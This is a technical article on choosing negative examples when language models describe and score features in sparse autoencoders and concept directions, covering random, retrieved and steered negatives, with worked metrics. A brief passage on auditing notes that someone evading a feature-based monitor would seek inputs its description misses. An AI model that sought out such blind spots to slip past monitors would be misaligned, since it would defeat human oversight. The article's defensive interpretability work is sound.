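# Choosing negative examples to explain what a model's feature detects: random samples, retrieved neighbours and generated counterfactuals

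## How features are described from examples, and where negatives enter

In automated interpretability research, one AI model describes in ordinary language what makes particular values inside another model go up. A neural network computes many thousands of these intermediate values when it processes a sentence or an image. The common method is to collect inputs on which a value is high, show them to a language model and ask what they have in common. Some pipelines also include inputs on which the value is low or zero, to show the language model where the pattern stops. Researchers call the high inputs positive examples and the low ones negative examples. Almost any input can serve as a negative example, and it matters which ones a researcher picks.

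### Features, sparse autoencoders and concept directions

A feature is a quantity that a network computes internally and that is high on some inputs and low or zero on others. A single neuron is the simplest case. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the describe-and-score method for language models by having GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model.

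Neurons are awkward to describe when they fire in unrelated contexts, as many appear to. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to get around this. It takes a model's internal activations, a vector z, and rewrites them as a list f(z), usually much longer than z, in which nearly all entries are zero. It then rebuilds an approximation ẑ from that list:

f(z) = σ(W_enc z + b_enc),  ẑ = W_dec f(z) + b_dec

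Training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b to bring ẑ as close to z as possible, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a σ that keeps only the k largest entries and zeroes the rest. Its largest SAE has 16 million entries and runs on activations from GPT-4. Each entry is one SAE feature and needs its own description, and that is far more descriptions than people could write by hand.

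Whether neurons are hard to interpret is an open question again. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that descriptions of SAE features scored significantly higher than descriptions of neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of features as SAE entries. In an October 2026 essay, covered by Hindustan Times in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such interpretations can guarantee a complete picture. The question matters little for choosing negatives, since neurons and SAE entries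 are described by the same procedure.

A concept direction is a vector v in the same space as the representation z. Projecting z onto v gives a(z) = ⟨v, z⟩, the sum of the products of their matching entries, which measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers with labelled data can find such a direction by training a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights serve as v. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* for 14 attributes of computer-generated faces, including beards, sunglasses and Santa hats. An SAE feature has two directions. The encoder weights detect the feature, and the decoder weights give its contribution to the rebuilt vector.

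Sorting inputs into positives and negatives requires a cut-off. An SAE feature counts as active on an input when its value is above zero. A probe's projection has no natural cut-off, so Meissen and colleagues use the threshold that best separates labelled examples in the training data, as measured by F1 (defined below). An input just under that threshold counts as a negative even if the concept is faintly present.

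### From activations to a description

The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues is typical for text. They run a language model over 10 million tokens (words or word pieces) of web text and record where each SAE feature fires. For each feature, they select 40 excerpts of 32 tokens on which it is active and give them to an explainer, the model that writes the description. They use Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They put markers around the active tokens in each excerpt and list the strength of each activation after the text. In an example in the prompt, "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" are marked in three excerpts, and the sample answer describes common idioms in text that conveys positive sentiment.

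Even the choice of positive examples changes the description. For one feature, the strongest activations alone led the explainer to write about the concept of a buffer, while excerpts from the whole range of activation led it to add "buff" and "Buffy". A second model that used these descriptions to classify unseen texts got 74% right with the narrower description and 93% with the wider one. For another feature, the strongest activations worked better, producing a description of food and leftovers (89%), while the full range produced a vague sentence about prepositions and articles (54%). Paulo and colleagues found that sampling from the full range does better on average, though not for every feature.

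### How a judge scores a description

That second model, the judge, receives the description and some held-out inputs, which the explainer was not given, and predicts which of them activate the feature. In the original scoring method, simulation, the judge predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Paulo and colleagues argue for treating the description as a yes-or-no classifier instead, because an SAE feature is zero on nearly all text, so the main thing to predict is whether it fires at all. Scoring it this way is also at least five times cheaper than simulation.

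Detection is the simplest version. The judge reads whole excerpts and says whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. A July 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described using fifty activating excerpts per feature, spread evenly over ten levels of activation, and twenty random excerpts on which the feature is inactive. The excerpts were shuffled and shown to the judge five at a time. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each kind, and Meissen and colleagues applied the method to images.

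Fuzzing tests a description at the level of single tokens. The judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked and answers whether the marked tokens fit the description. In EleutherAI's 2024 recipe, a negative is an excerpt on which the feature fires, but with the wrong tokens marked. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, a negative is an excerpt on which the feature does not fire, with random tokens marked.

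A description can score much higher on fuzzing than on detection. One feature in the study by Paulo and colleagues fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its description, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. In fuzzing, the judge could match the highlighted "is" to the description, but detection has no highlighting, so the judge could not tell this feature's sentences from other sentences with a linking verb.

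Fuzzing looks less trustworthy after *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), which examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 features. A rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of positives accepted and the share of negatives rejected) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. The rule works because the pipeline crops each activating excerpt around its peak, which puts a mark in the middle, while marks in the negatives rarely land there. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and when the negatives' marks are placed at random, the rule drops to 0.880 and is no longer clearly better than the judges. Detection avoids this particular shortcut because it shows the text without marks.

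van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four scores on two models and likewise found detection the most stable and fuzzing unreliable under every change they tried. Detection's stability is relative, though. When they redrew the examples from the same corpus, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as often as chance would predict, or less. An average over many features is worth more than the score of any one.

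Detection results often come as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the inputs the judge accepts that really do activate the feature. Recall is the share of the activating inputs that the judge accepts. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and sits nearer to the lower of the two. On a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.5. A judge that says yes to everything gets 0.67, with perfect recall and a precision of one half, which is worth remembering when F1 scores in the sixties turn up.

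### A description that is too broad and one that is too narrow

EleutherAI illustrates both kinds of failure with a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "fires on 'stop'" is too broad. It covers every activating text, so recall is high, but it also covers texts about bus stops, so precision is low. The description "fires on 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision but misses "won't stop", which lowers recall.

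The example comes from a real neuron that Leo Gao found during the 2023 project of Bills and colleagues. Gao was also the first on that project to notice that the descriptions were too broad. Gao and colleagues later reported that a description covering all instances of "stop" still earned a high simulation score. They expect this kind of failure to get worse as SAEs get larger and their features more specific.

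An invented example shows how much the scores depend on the negatives. Suppose the judge's test has 100 activating excerpts, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop", and 100 random negatives, none of which contains the word "stop". A judge that applies the broad description faithfully makes no mistakes, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1. If the negatives are instead 100 excerpts that contain "stop" in other settings, such as "the next stop" or "they stop for lunch", the judge accepts all of them, and precision falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. The narrow description gets a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75 on either test. The broad description therefore has a higher F1 than the narrow one with random negatives, but a lower F1 with hard negatives (those that closely resemble the positives). No negative would reveal what is wrong with the narrow description, because that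 requires positives with "won't".

EleutherAI itself concluded in 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak signal for precision, and the problem persists. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists it as a limitation of current pipelines, giving the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn some of their descriptions into search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' actual behaviour. Roughly half the descriptions were near perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees, which suggests that the fault is common. The paper names better hard-negative sampling and synthetic data as promising remedies.

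### The explainer's negatives and the judge's negatives

Researchers may put negatives in the explainer's prompt, where they influence the description, and must put them in the judge's test, where they influence the description's score. These are separate decisions, and many pipelines use negatives only in the test. Paulo and colleagues, for example, give their explainer no negatives, although half of their judge's test consists of them.

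*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the same separation. The explainer sees only activating excerpts, up to ten of the strongest and five from each quarter of the activation range. The judge works on excerpts from different articles, up to 50 activating ones and 50 random inactive ones. A further test uses up to 50 inactive excerpts on which a similar feature fires.

A user can easily change the explainer's negatives and the judge's negatives at the same time by accident. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for its library Delphi, describes an optional explainer that takes positives and negatives in one prompt. The example settings are 15 positives and 5 negatives. The library switches to this explainer automatically when a user asks for inactive texts that resemble the active ones. Anyone who compares scores before and after that switch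 should check whether the judge's negatives have also changed.

If the explainer's negatives and the judge's negatives have both changed, the scores are hard to compare. An explainer that is shown "the next stop" as a negative has a reason to mention "don't" and "won't", and may well write a better description. A test with random negatives won't show the improvement, because a description that mentions only "stop" already gets full marks. A test with hard negatives will show it, but the older description's score also falls for reasons unrelated to the explainer. Hard negatives in the judge's test matter most for generic labels such as "plural nouns", which *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) finds on 101 different features.

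Meissen and colleagues vary the negatives in the explainer's prompt and separately test every resulting description on a balanced set of up to 100 positive and 100 negative images per concept. When they resampled that test set, the average score on the face images had a standard deviation of 0.33 percentage points, and they treat differences above 0.6 points on those images as real.

### Steering a representation along a concept direction

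A random negative requires only a list of inputs with low activation. A closer match to a given positive requires some idea of what that positive would look like with the concept turned down and everything else left alone. Meissen and colleagues get this from steering, which shifts a representation z along the concept direction v until its activation reaches a chosen target a*:

z* = z + v(a* − a(z)) / ‖v‖²

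The fraction is the number of copies of v to add. Each copy raises the activation by ⟨v, v⟩ = ‖v‖², the squared length of v, so the number needed is the gap a* − a(z) divided by ‖v‖². For example, if v = (2, 1) and z = (3, 1), then a(z) = 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and ‖v‖² = 4 + 1 = 5. For a target of a* = 2, the gap is −5 and the fraction is −1, so z* = z − v = (1, 0). The new activation is 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, which matches the target.

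Steering along v doesn't change a vector's projection onto directions orthogonal to v. The projection of z onto (1, −2) is 1 both before and after the shift. Projections onto directions that overlap with v do change, and the one onto (1, 0) falls from 3 to 1. If a model's direction for "hat" overlaps with its direction for "beard", reducing "beard" also reduces "hat". The steered vector therefore differs from the original only in the target concept to the extent that the model represents its concepts in orthogonal directions. With SAE features, steering follows the decoder direction, but the encoder determines whether the feature is active, so reaching the target value along the decoder direction doesn't guarantee that the encoder outputs zero.

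The result, z*, is also a vector, and an explainer needs an image. Meissen and colleagues either search the dataset for the real image whose representation is nearest to z*, or generate an image from z* with a diffusion model, an image generator conditioned on such vectors.

Negative examples for a prompt or a test can be chosen in several ways. Random negatives are drawn from inputs on which the feature has low or zero activation. Retrieved negatives are real inputs close to the positives, found by searching from a steered vector, as here, or by comparing whole texts for similarity, as in Delphi. Generated counterfactuals are synthetic inputs meant to match a positive in everything except the target concept. A researcher who has a draft description can also target its mistakes by looking for inputs that fit the draft but leave the feature inactive.

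## The case for random low-activation negatives

A researcher who has recorded a feature's activations over a corpus already has a nearly unlimited supply of random negatives. The feature is at or near zero on almost every input, so the researcher can exclude the active inputs and sample from the rest, without a similarity search or an image generator. The sampled inputs are varied and seldom contain the concept.

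Random negatives are rarely mislabelled, because most concepts are rare. A negative is mislabelled if it contains the concept but the feature does not activate on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept appears in one excerpt in 1,000 and the feature misses a fifth of those excerpts. About one random negative in 5,000 then contains the concept, and a prompt with 20 negatives has a 0.4% chance of including one. Searching for negatives close to the positives makes mislabelling more likely, because the missed cases are also close to the positives. Random negatives are mislabelled more often when the concept is common. If half the photographs in a collection show an indoor scene and a probe for "indoor" misses a tenth of them, then 5 of every 55 negatives, or 9%, are indoor photographs.

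Random inputs also resemble the inputs to which people will later apply the description. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) repeats this argument from Bills and colleagues, who scored some descriptions on random excerpts alone. They sampled the excerpts uniformly from held-out training data, so the score measured how well a description captured the neuron's behaviour on the kind of text the model had learned from.

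### What random negatives cancel

An explainer that sees only positives can't determine which of their shared properties matter. For example, twenty portraits that activate a "beard" feature all show a face as well as a beard. The explainer may leave out faces because they are common in general, but it has no information about how common they are in this corpus. Twenty random negatives provide that information, since they also show faces. Meissen and colleagues instruct their explainer to describe the single visual concept that the positives have and the negatives lack. Adding random negatives raised the average F1 in all their comparisons, though the gain on tissue images was within noise. FALCON, an earlier method introduced in *Identifying interpretable subspaces in image representations*, similarly uses low-activation images to remove spurious concepts from a feature's description.

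The cancellation is easiest to see in an older technique. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether a user's concept, such as stripes, affects a classifier's decision, such as "zebra". The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear probe that separates the two sets in one layer of the network gives a direction for the concept, called a concept activation vector. For each zebra picture, Kim and colleagues then measure whether a small step along that vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". The concept's score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would, and a share near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

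A simpler way to get the vector is to subtract the average activation of the random pictures from the average activation of the striped ones:

v = mean(striped) − mean(random)

Suppose a layer has three coordinates, for "is a photograph", "has a strong texture" and "has stripes". If striped pictures average (1, 0.9, 1) and random pictures average (1, 0.2, 0.05), the difference is (0, 0.7, 0.95). The photograph coordinate cancels because the whole corpus shares it, but most of the texture coordinate remains because striped things have more texture than the average picture. If the negatives were dotted pictures averaging (1, 0.9, 0), the difference would be (0, 0, 1), leaving only the stripes coordinate.

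Kim and colleagues used random pictures as the default negatives. For finer comparisons, they trained "relative" vectors with related concepts as negatives, for example using dots and meshes as the negatives for stripes. Many of their experiments use relative vectors.

An explainer that reads examples faces the same limit, even though it doesn't subtract averages. Random negatives rule out what is common in the corpus, but not a confounder that is common among the positives and rare elsewhere. The contrast can even make such a confounder stand out. Meissen and colleagues used random negatives to label 14 known face attributes. The labels for "sunglasses", "eyes closed" and "bald" were essentially correct, but "blonde hair" became "Light blonde hair and pale pigmentation", and "dark hair" became "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". The probes don't match the attributes perfectly, which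 may explain some of the extra detail, but pale skin is the kind of confounder that random faces would not rule out.

A random test set has the same problem, because it reproduces the corpus's correlations. Meissen and colleagues calculate the wrong label's score under simplifying assumptions. Let ϕ be the F1 that the correct label would get. Let c be the probability that the wrong label applies when the true concept is present, and also the probability that the true concept is present when the wrong label applies. The wrong label then gets an F1 of about c × ϕ. With c = 0.95 and ϕ = 0.9, that is 0.855, only 0.045 below the correct label's F1.

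### Zero or low, how many, and from which documents

An SAE feature's activation can be exactly zero on a negative example, while a probe's can only be low. Inputs far below the probe's cut-off are cleaner negatives, but they give the explainer little information about where the feature begins to respond.

Splitting inputs at zero activation also ignores how strongly a feature fires. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) divide each feature's inputs into low, medium and high activation and have the judge rank one input from each group. They tested this on 80 synthetic features, pairing each correct description with one that swapped the high and medium cases. The correct description scored higher for all 80 features under ranking, but for at most 22 under yes-or-no scoring. The yes-or-no result is unsurprising because the swap doesn't change which inputs activate the feature.

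Zhang and Wang also explain why positives and negatives need separate draws. They imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A test set drawn uniformly from the corpus would probably contain neither, so a description that mentions only Socrates would get a perfect score because the right answer for every example would be "does not fire". A feature that fires on nearly everything leaves almost no negatives to draw.

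There is less evidence on how many negatives to use. Meissen and colleagues varied the number of example images from 1 to 24. With GPT-4.1 as the explainer, average F1 on faces rose from 48.2% with one to 59.3% with eight and 60.9% with 24. But they increased positives and negatives together, so the gain can't be attributed to the negatives alone.

Work on concept activation vectors has studied the number of random examples in more detail, because a different random set gives a different vector. Kim and colleagues noticed that even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its scores differed consistently from 0.5. Later researchers often use fewer repeats. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) uses 30 by default, each with the same positives and a different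 random set.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. For the difference of averages this is the familiar rule for a sample mean:

variance of v = (total variance of one random example) / N

Doubling N therefore halves the variance. Random examples are easier to collect than positives, since unlabelled pictures are plentiful, while a typical concept in a widely used labelled image set has only about 50 positives. But the concept's final score did not always stabilise as N grew, because it depends only on the sign of each picture's sensitivity, and sensitivities near zero keep changing sign from run to run. For a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging several runs with a modest N rather than using one run with a large N.

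Nobody seems to have made the same measurement for written descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues found instability when they redrew the activating examples, so their result does not separately measure the effect of the negatives. Until someone measures that, an easy precaution is to write the description several times with different random negatives and see whether it changes.

The last choice is whether to draw negatives from the same documents as the positives. Negatives drawn from the whole corpus almost always come from different documents, which leaves topic and style as possible explanations. If a feature fires on quantities in recipes, an explainer given random web text as negatives can settle on "cooking". An excerpt from the same recipe where the feature doesn't fire rules out that explanation. However, same-document negatives are more likely to be mislabelled, because a passage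 on the same topic is more likely to contain the concept.

Many pipelines already include some same-document contrast, though it is rarely described that way. Bills and colleagues gave their explainer each token of an excerpt with its activation, so the inactive tokens showed where the neuron stayed off. EleutherAI's original fuzzing test turned this contrast into questions for a judge by marking inactive tokens in activating texts. The judge mostly failed to recognise the wrongly marked examples. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard, and found this concerning because it had chosen the wrong tokens at random. Negatives from the same text can evidently be difficult even when they aren't selected for difficulty.

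### Top-and-random scoring

Bills and colleagues used random text mainly to score descriptions. They had a random-only score and a "top-and-random" score, which mixes the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly with random ones. Paulo and colleagues say the mixture became the standard for simulation scoring. They say the top excerpts bias the score, but researchers accept this because including them reduces noise with little compute.

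*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* describes a weakness in each score. A small random-only sample may contain no text on which the neuron fires or the judge predicts that it will, so it can miss the neuron's behaviour altogether. Top-and-random scoring guarantees some strong activations, but it tends to accept descriptions that are too broad because it penalises predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high. The top excerpts reveal predictions that are too low, while predictions that are too high reduce the score only if the random half happens to include a text that fits the description but does not activate the neuron.

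Many pipelines replaced simulation with detection but kept the same source of negatives. In 2026, Van der Ben and colleagues still computed detection scores from top-activating excerpts and random negatives.

### The objection that random negatives are too easy

EleutherAI criticised its own detection and fuzzing scores, along with simulation, for leaning towards recall, and called random counterexamples a weak signal for precision. Paulo and colleagues explain in an appendix that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random non-activating excerpts are very diverse and unlikely to contain any particular word. A test built from such excerpts can't show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in a certain context.

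More targeted tests suggest that explanations are less accurate than their scores imply. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the descriptions that Bills and colleagues had generated for GPT-2 XL neurons by checking whether each neuron fires on all texts that refer to the described concept, and only on those. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates.

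A little arithmetic shows how easily a random sample misses a confusion. Call an input confusable if it fits an over-broad description but leaves the feature inactive. If a fraction p of inputs is confusable, the chance that n random draws include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The frequencies in this table are illustrative and don't come from any measured feature.

| Confusable inputs | 5 draws | 20 draws | 100 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
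|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 9.6% | 33% | 87% | about 150 |
| 1 in 500 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | about 15,000 |

The three sample sizes come from Delphi's example prompt, EleutherAI's 2024 detection test and the test that Paulo and colleagues use. If one input in 500 is confusable, even the largest of these samples contains no confusable inputs more than four times out of five.

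Even when a random sample includes a confusable input, the score may barely change. Suppose a judge accepts all 100 positives and wrongly accepts the one confusable excerpt among 100 negatives. Precision is 100/101, or 0.990, and F1 is 0.995, which is only half a percentage point below a perfect score and too small a drop to reject the description. The same excerpt could help more in the explainer's prompt, but the sample there is usually smaller and so less likely to include it.

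Drawing more negatives helps, but it costs more because the judge has to read every additional excerpt, even though the activations are already on disk. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection with 100 excerpts per feature costs $588 per 100,000 features when Llama 3.1 70B is the judge. The cost grows in proportion to the number of excerpts, so 1,500 per feature would cost about $8,800. Nearly all of that would be spent on excerpts that the judge could classify correctly from any roughly accurate description.

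### When a rare confusion matters

One answer to the objection is that users rarely meet the confusions that random sampling rarely finds. A description that is wrong on one ordinary input in 500 predicts the feature correctly on 99.8% of them. Random negatives weight each mistake by how often it occurs, which is sensible for a summary of what a feature does on everyday text. They also catch common mistakes. For example, the vague description about prepositions and articles did little better than chance because ordinary text is full of both.

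The answer holds for broad features but not for narrow ones. If a feature fires on one input in 1,000, a confusion that occurs on one in 500 is twice as common as the feature, so two-thirds of the inputs that fit the description are false alarms. The 99.8% then consists mostly of texts unrelated to the feature. Most features in large SAEs are at least this rare.

Auditing is another exception, because an auditor may care about inputs that the corpus hardly covers. OpenAI conceded in its summary of the 2023 neuron work that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The reason Bills and colleagues gave is that the descriptions are "simply describing a correlation". Someone trying to evade a monitor will look for such texts on purpose, so their frequency in web text doesn't show how often the monitor will receive them.

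The frequency of an error is also a poor guide to its harm when the rare inputs are the important ones. Suppose a medical chatbot has a monitor built on a feature described as "questions about drug doses", but the feature fires only on questions about doses for adults. Questions about children's doses might make up one input in 5,000. A test with 100 random negatives would have about a 2% chance of including one, and the description would pass with a nearly perfect score while the monitor missed every question about a child's dose.

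## The case for retrieving near neighbours of the activating examples

An ideal negative for that drug-dose monitor is a real question about a child's dose. It resembles the activating questions in almost every way, but the feature stays at zero, so an explainer shown both has evidence for the explanation "doses for adults". Retrieval can find such inputs even when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. The researcher takes an activating example, searches the corpus for similar inputs and keeps those on which the feature is inactive.

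Retrieving near neighbours makes informative negatives much more common. If one negative in 500 fits an over-broad description, five random draws have only a 1% chance of including one. Suppose a search narrows the negatives to the 1% closest to the positives, and all those that fit the description are among them. One candidate in five then fits, and five random draws have a 67% chance of including at least one. The explainer reads no more text than before. The search only adds computing one vector per input and a lookup, which takes little compute compared with having a large language model read the same inputs.

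Retrieved negatives are also natural sentences from the same corpus as the positives, and their activations are already stored. An edited or generated sentence may contain odd phrasing that the explainer mistakes for the relevant difference, and the researcher has to run it through the network to learn whether the feature fires.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from image models. The strongest images for one SAE feature nearly all show a spider on a web. Labelling methods that did not use near negatives produced "spider" or "garden spider". The nearest low-activation images showed spiders and insects without webs, and a method that used them produced "spider web". One of the strongest images shows a web with no spider, which supports that label. In a model for skin images, several methods labelled a feature "trichoscopic close-up",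 after the magnifying technique used for the pictures. The near negatives were close-ups of the same kind, and using them changed the label to "longitudinal nail streaks".

Bouanani and colleagues also tested near negatives in an explainer's prompt. For 200 SAE features, they showed the explainer nine activating images, either alone or with nine near negatives, and asked for three labels per feature. With near negatives, 529 of the 600 labels were distinct, up from 390 without them. Near negatives also raised the correlation between a feature's activations and a second model's estimate of how well the label fits each image. This increase was significant for all but one explainer and exceeded 18% in the best case. The comparison prompts had no negatives, however, so random negatives might have produced some of the same gain.

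How much retrieval helps depends on how it measures nearness. Two sentences can be close in topic but far apart in grammar, and two photographs can share a background but show different objects. Each method below measures nearness in a different space, so each finds different negatives.

### Searching by the meaning of the whole text

EleutherAI's library Delphi searches with sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The example in Delphi's documentation uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small open model whose vectors have 384 entries. Delphi computes vectors for the activating and non-activating excerpts, builds an index with FAISS (Meta's library for fast similarity search) and looks up non-activating excerpts that are close to the activating ones. If e(x) is the vector for excerpt x, the simplest form of this search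 picks, for each positive x⁺,

x⁻ = the inactive x with the largest cos(e(x⁺), e(x))

where cos(a, b) = ⟨a, b⟩ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). This cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The example prompt has room for only five of them, so a feature with many possible confusions will have most of them left out.

For example, the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" is active on "don't stop the music, the kids are still dancing". Suppose we search for neighbours of this sentence in a corpus that contains the four inactive excerpts below. The similarities are invented, but a sentence-embedding model would probably give a similar order, because it mainly represents what a text is about.

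| Inactive excerpt | Similarity to the positive | Description it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| "turn up the music, the kids love dancing" | 0.80 | "music and dancing" |
| "the kids stop dancing when the music ends" | 0.75 | "music and dancing"; "stop" |
| "don't worry, the party is almost over" | 0.40 | "don't" |
| "the next stop is the central library" | 0.10 | "stop" |

A search for one negative returns the excerpt about turning up the music, which rules out the topic as a description but not the word "stop". A search for two also returns the excerpt about children who stop dancing, which rules out "stop" on its own. In a real corpus, hundreds of texts about dancing children might rank above the first one that contains "stop". Sentence embeddings therefore work better for features that respond to a topic than for features that respond to a word in a particular grammatical setting. Embedding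 only the few words around the activating token would make the search more sensitive to wording.

Bouanani and colleagues use the same method for images. They compute the vectors with CLIP, a type of model that gives images and their matching captions similar vectors. For each activating image, they choose as the negative the nearest image on which the feature's activation is below its average over the dataset.

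### Matching on all the other features

An outside embedding model may ignore distinctions that matter to the network under study. FALCON, the 2023 method from *Identifying interpretable subspaces in image representations*, avoids this by measuring nearness with the network's own features, leaving out the one it is trying to describe. Let h(x) be the network's representation of image x, scaled to length 1, and let h₋ᵢ(x) be the same list without entry i. Let m be the average of h₋ᵢ over the strongly activating images. An image qualifies as a near negative for feature i if

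hᵢ(x) < the average of hᵢ over the dataset, and ⟨h₋ᵢ(x), m⟩ ≥ 0.7

An image that passes has low activation on the target feature but resembles the positives on everything else the network represents. The method works best when entry i alone represents the concept. If other entries also respond to the concept, matching on them selects negatives that contain it.

The threshold of 0.7 also becomes harder to reach as the activating images get more varied, because the average of dissimilar vectors is short. If the length of m is below 0.7, no image can pass. The FALCON paper includes an example of a group of features for which the search found no near negatives.

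FALCON builds its explanations from caption words instead of showing the images to an explainer. It matches each image to the five most similar captions in a collection of 400 million, takes the nouns, verbs and adjectives from those captions, and scores each word by how well it fits the activating images. It then removes any word that also comes up for the near negatives. For one feature, the highest-scoring words were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The near negatives included other white dogs, so FALCON removed "white" and "dog" and kept the rest. The remaining words are more specific, since a komondor is a breed of dog with a corded coat.

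In a test with 115 features, people preferred FALCON's words 86% of the time and those of MILAN, an earlier captioning method, 13% of the time. Participants saw the activating images and FALCON's near negatives, and chose the words that best described the activating images but not the negatives. This gave FALCON an advantage, because it had already used those negatives to remove words and MILAN had not.

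### Steering first, then retrieving

FALCON and the embedding searches look for images close to the unmodified positives. Meissen and colleagues first calculate where a matching negative should lie. They use the equation given earlier to steer a positive's representation z⁺ along the concept direction until its activation falls to a target a* in the negative range. They then search for the real image closest to the steered vector z*.

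The target mirrors the way they choose positives. If the positives come from the part of the positive activations above percentile q, the target is

a* = the activation at percentile (q + 100)/2 among the negatives

For positives from the top tenth, q is 90 and the target is the 95th percentile of the negatives. With GPT-4.1 as the explainer, the best values of q were 80 for faces, 40 for tissue and 50 for satellite images, which give targets at the 90th, 70th and 75th percentiles. A target this high keeps z* close to the original image, which helps matching, but it also puts z* closer to the cut-off than most negatives are.

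Meissen and colleagues try two measures of distance for the search. Write z(x) for the representation of image x, and a(z) for the list of all K concept activations of a representation z. The embedding version uses cosine distance between representations, and the concept version uses Euclidean distance between the lists of activations:

x⁻ = the x with the smallest 1 − cos(z(x), z*)

x⁻ = the x with the smallest ‖a(z(x)) − a(z*)‖

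Both formulas search the whole collection without requiring the target feature to be inactive on the result, so they can return an image that contains the concept, or even the original positive. Steering moves the vector by a distance of |a* − a(z⁺)| / ‖v‖, and if that is less than the usual gap between two images, the nearest real image may well be the original positive. In the concept version, the target is only one of the 512 features in the SAE for the face images, so an image that matches well on the others can rank first while the target is still high. Restricting the search to images below the cut-off would prevent these errors.

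Both versions scored below random negatives on all three image collections. Meissen and colleagues take this as a sign that real images that differ only in the desired concept are rare. The missing restriction might also have contributed, and their comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Borrowing examples from a similar feature

An SAE provides another measure of nearness, the similarity between its features' decoder vectors. Larger SAEs tend to split a broad feature into several narrower ones (feature splitting), and these often have similar decoder vectors. A description that fits one may also fit its neighbours. Researchers can find the features whose decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the target's, and use the inputs that activate them as negatives.

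In 2024, EleutherAI tested the judge using the top ten activating excerpts from the ten nearest features as negatives. The judge's balanced accuracy fell from over 80% with random negatives to about chance, and rose again as the neighbouring features became less similar. EleutherAI concluded that the descriptions were too imprecise to distinguish similar contexts. But similar features often fire on the same text, and the test did not remove excerpts that also activated the target feature, so the judge's correct decisions to accept them were counted as errors.

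This co-occurrence problem is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the positives and 20% of ordinary negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. If half the neighbours' excerpts also activate the target, and the judge accepts 80% of those, it accepts 50% of the supposed negatives and its balanced accuracy falls to 65%. For balanced accuracy to fall to 50%, the judge would also have to accept 80% of the genuine negatives. Unless nearly all the excerpts were mislabelled, many of the descriptions were too broad.

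The remedy is to keep only the excerpts on which the target is inactive. In the "stop" example, suppose the nearest decoder vectors belong to one feature for bus and train stops, another for the verb "stop" and another for "don't" before a verb. Their strongest excerpts might be

- "the next stop is the central library"
- "they stop for lunch at noon"
- "it just won't stop raining"
- "don't worry, the party is almost over"

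The target also fires on the excerpt about rain, so the filter removes it. Otherwise, "won't stop" would be among the negatives, and the explainer might write the too-narrow description, "'stop' after 'don't'". Of the remaining excerpts, the library and lunch ones rule out "stop" on its own, and the party one rules out "don't" on its own. The sentence-embedding search ranked the library excerpt last because it wasn't about music. The decoder search finds it because both features concern the word "stop".

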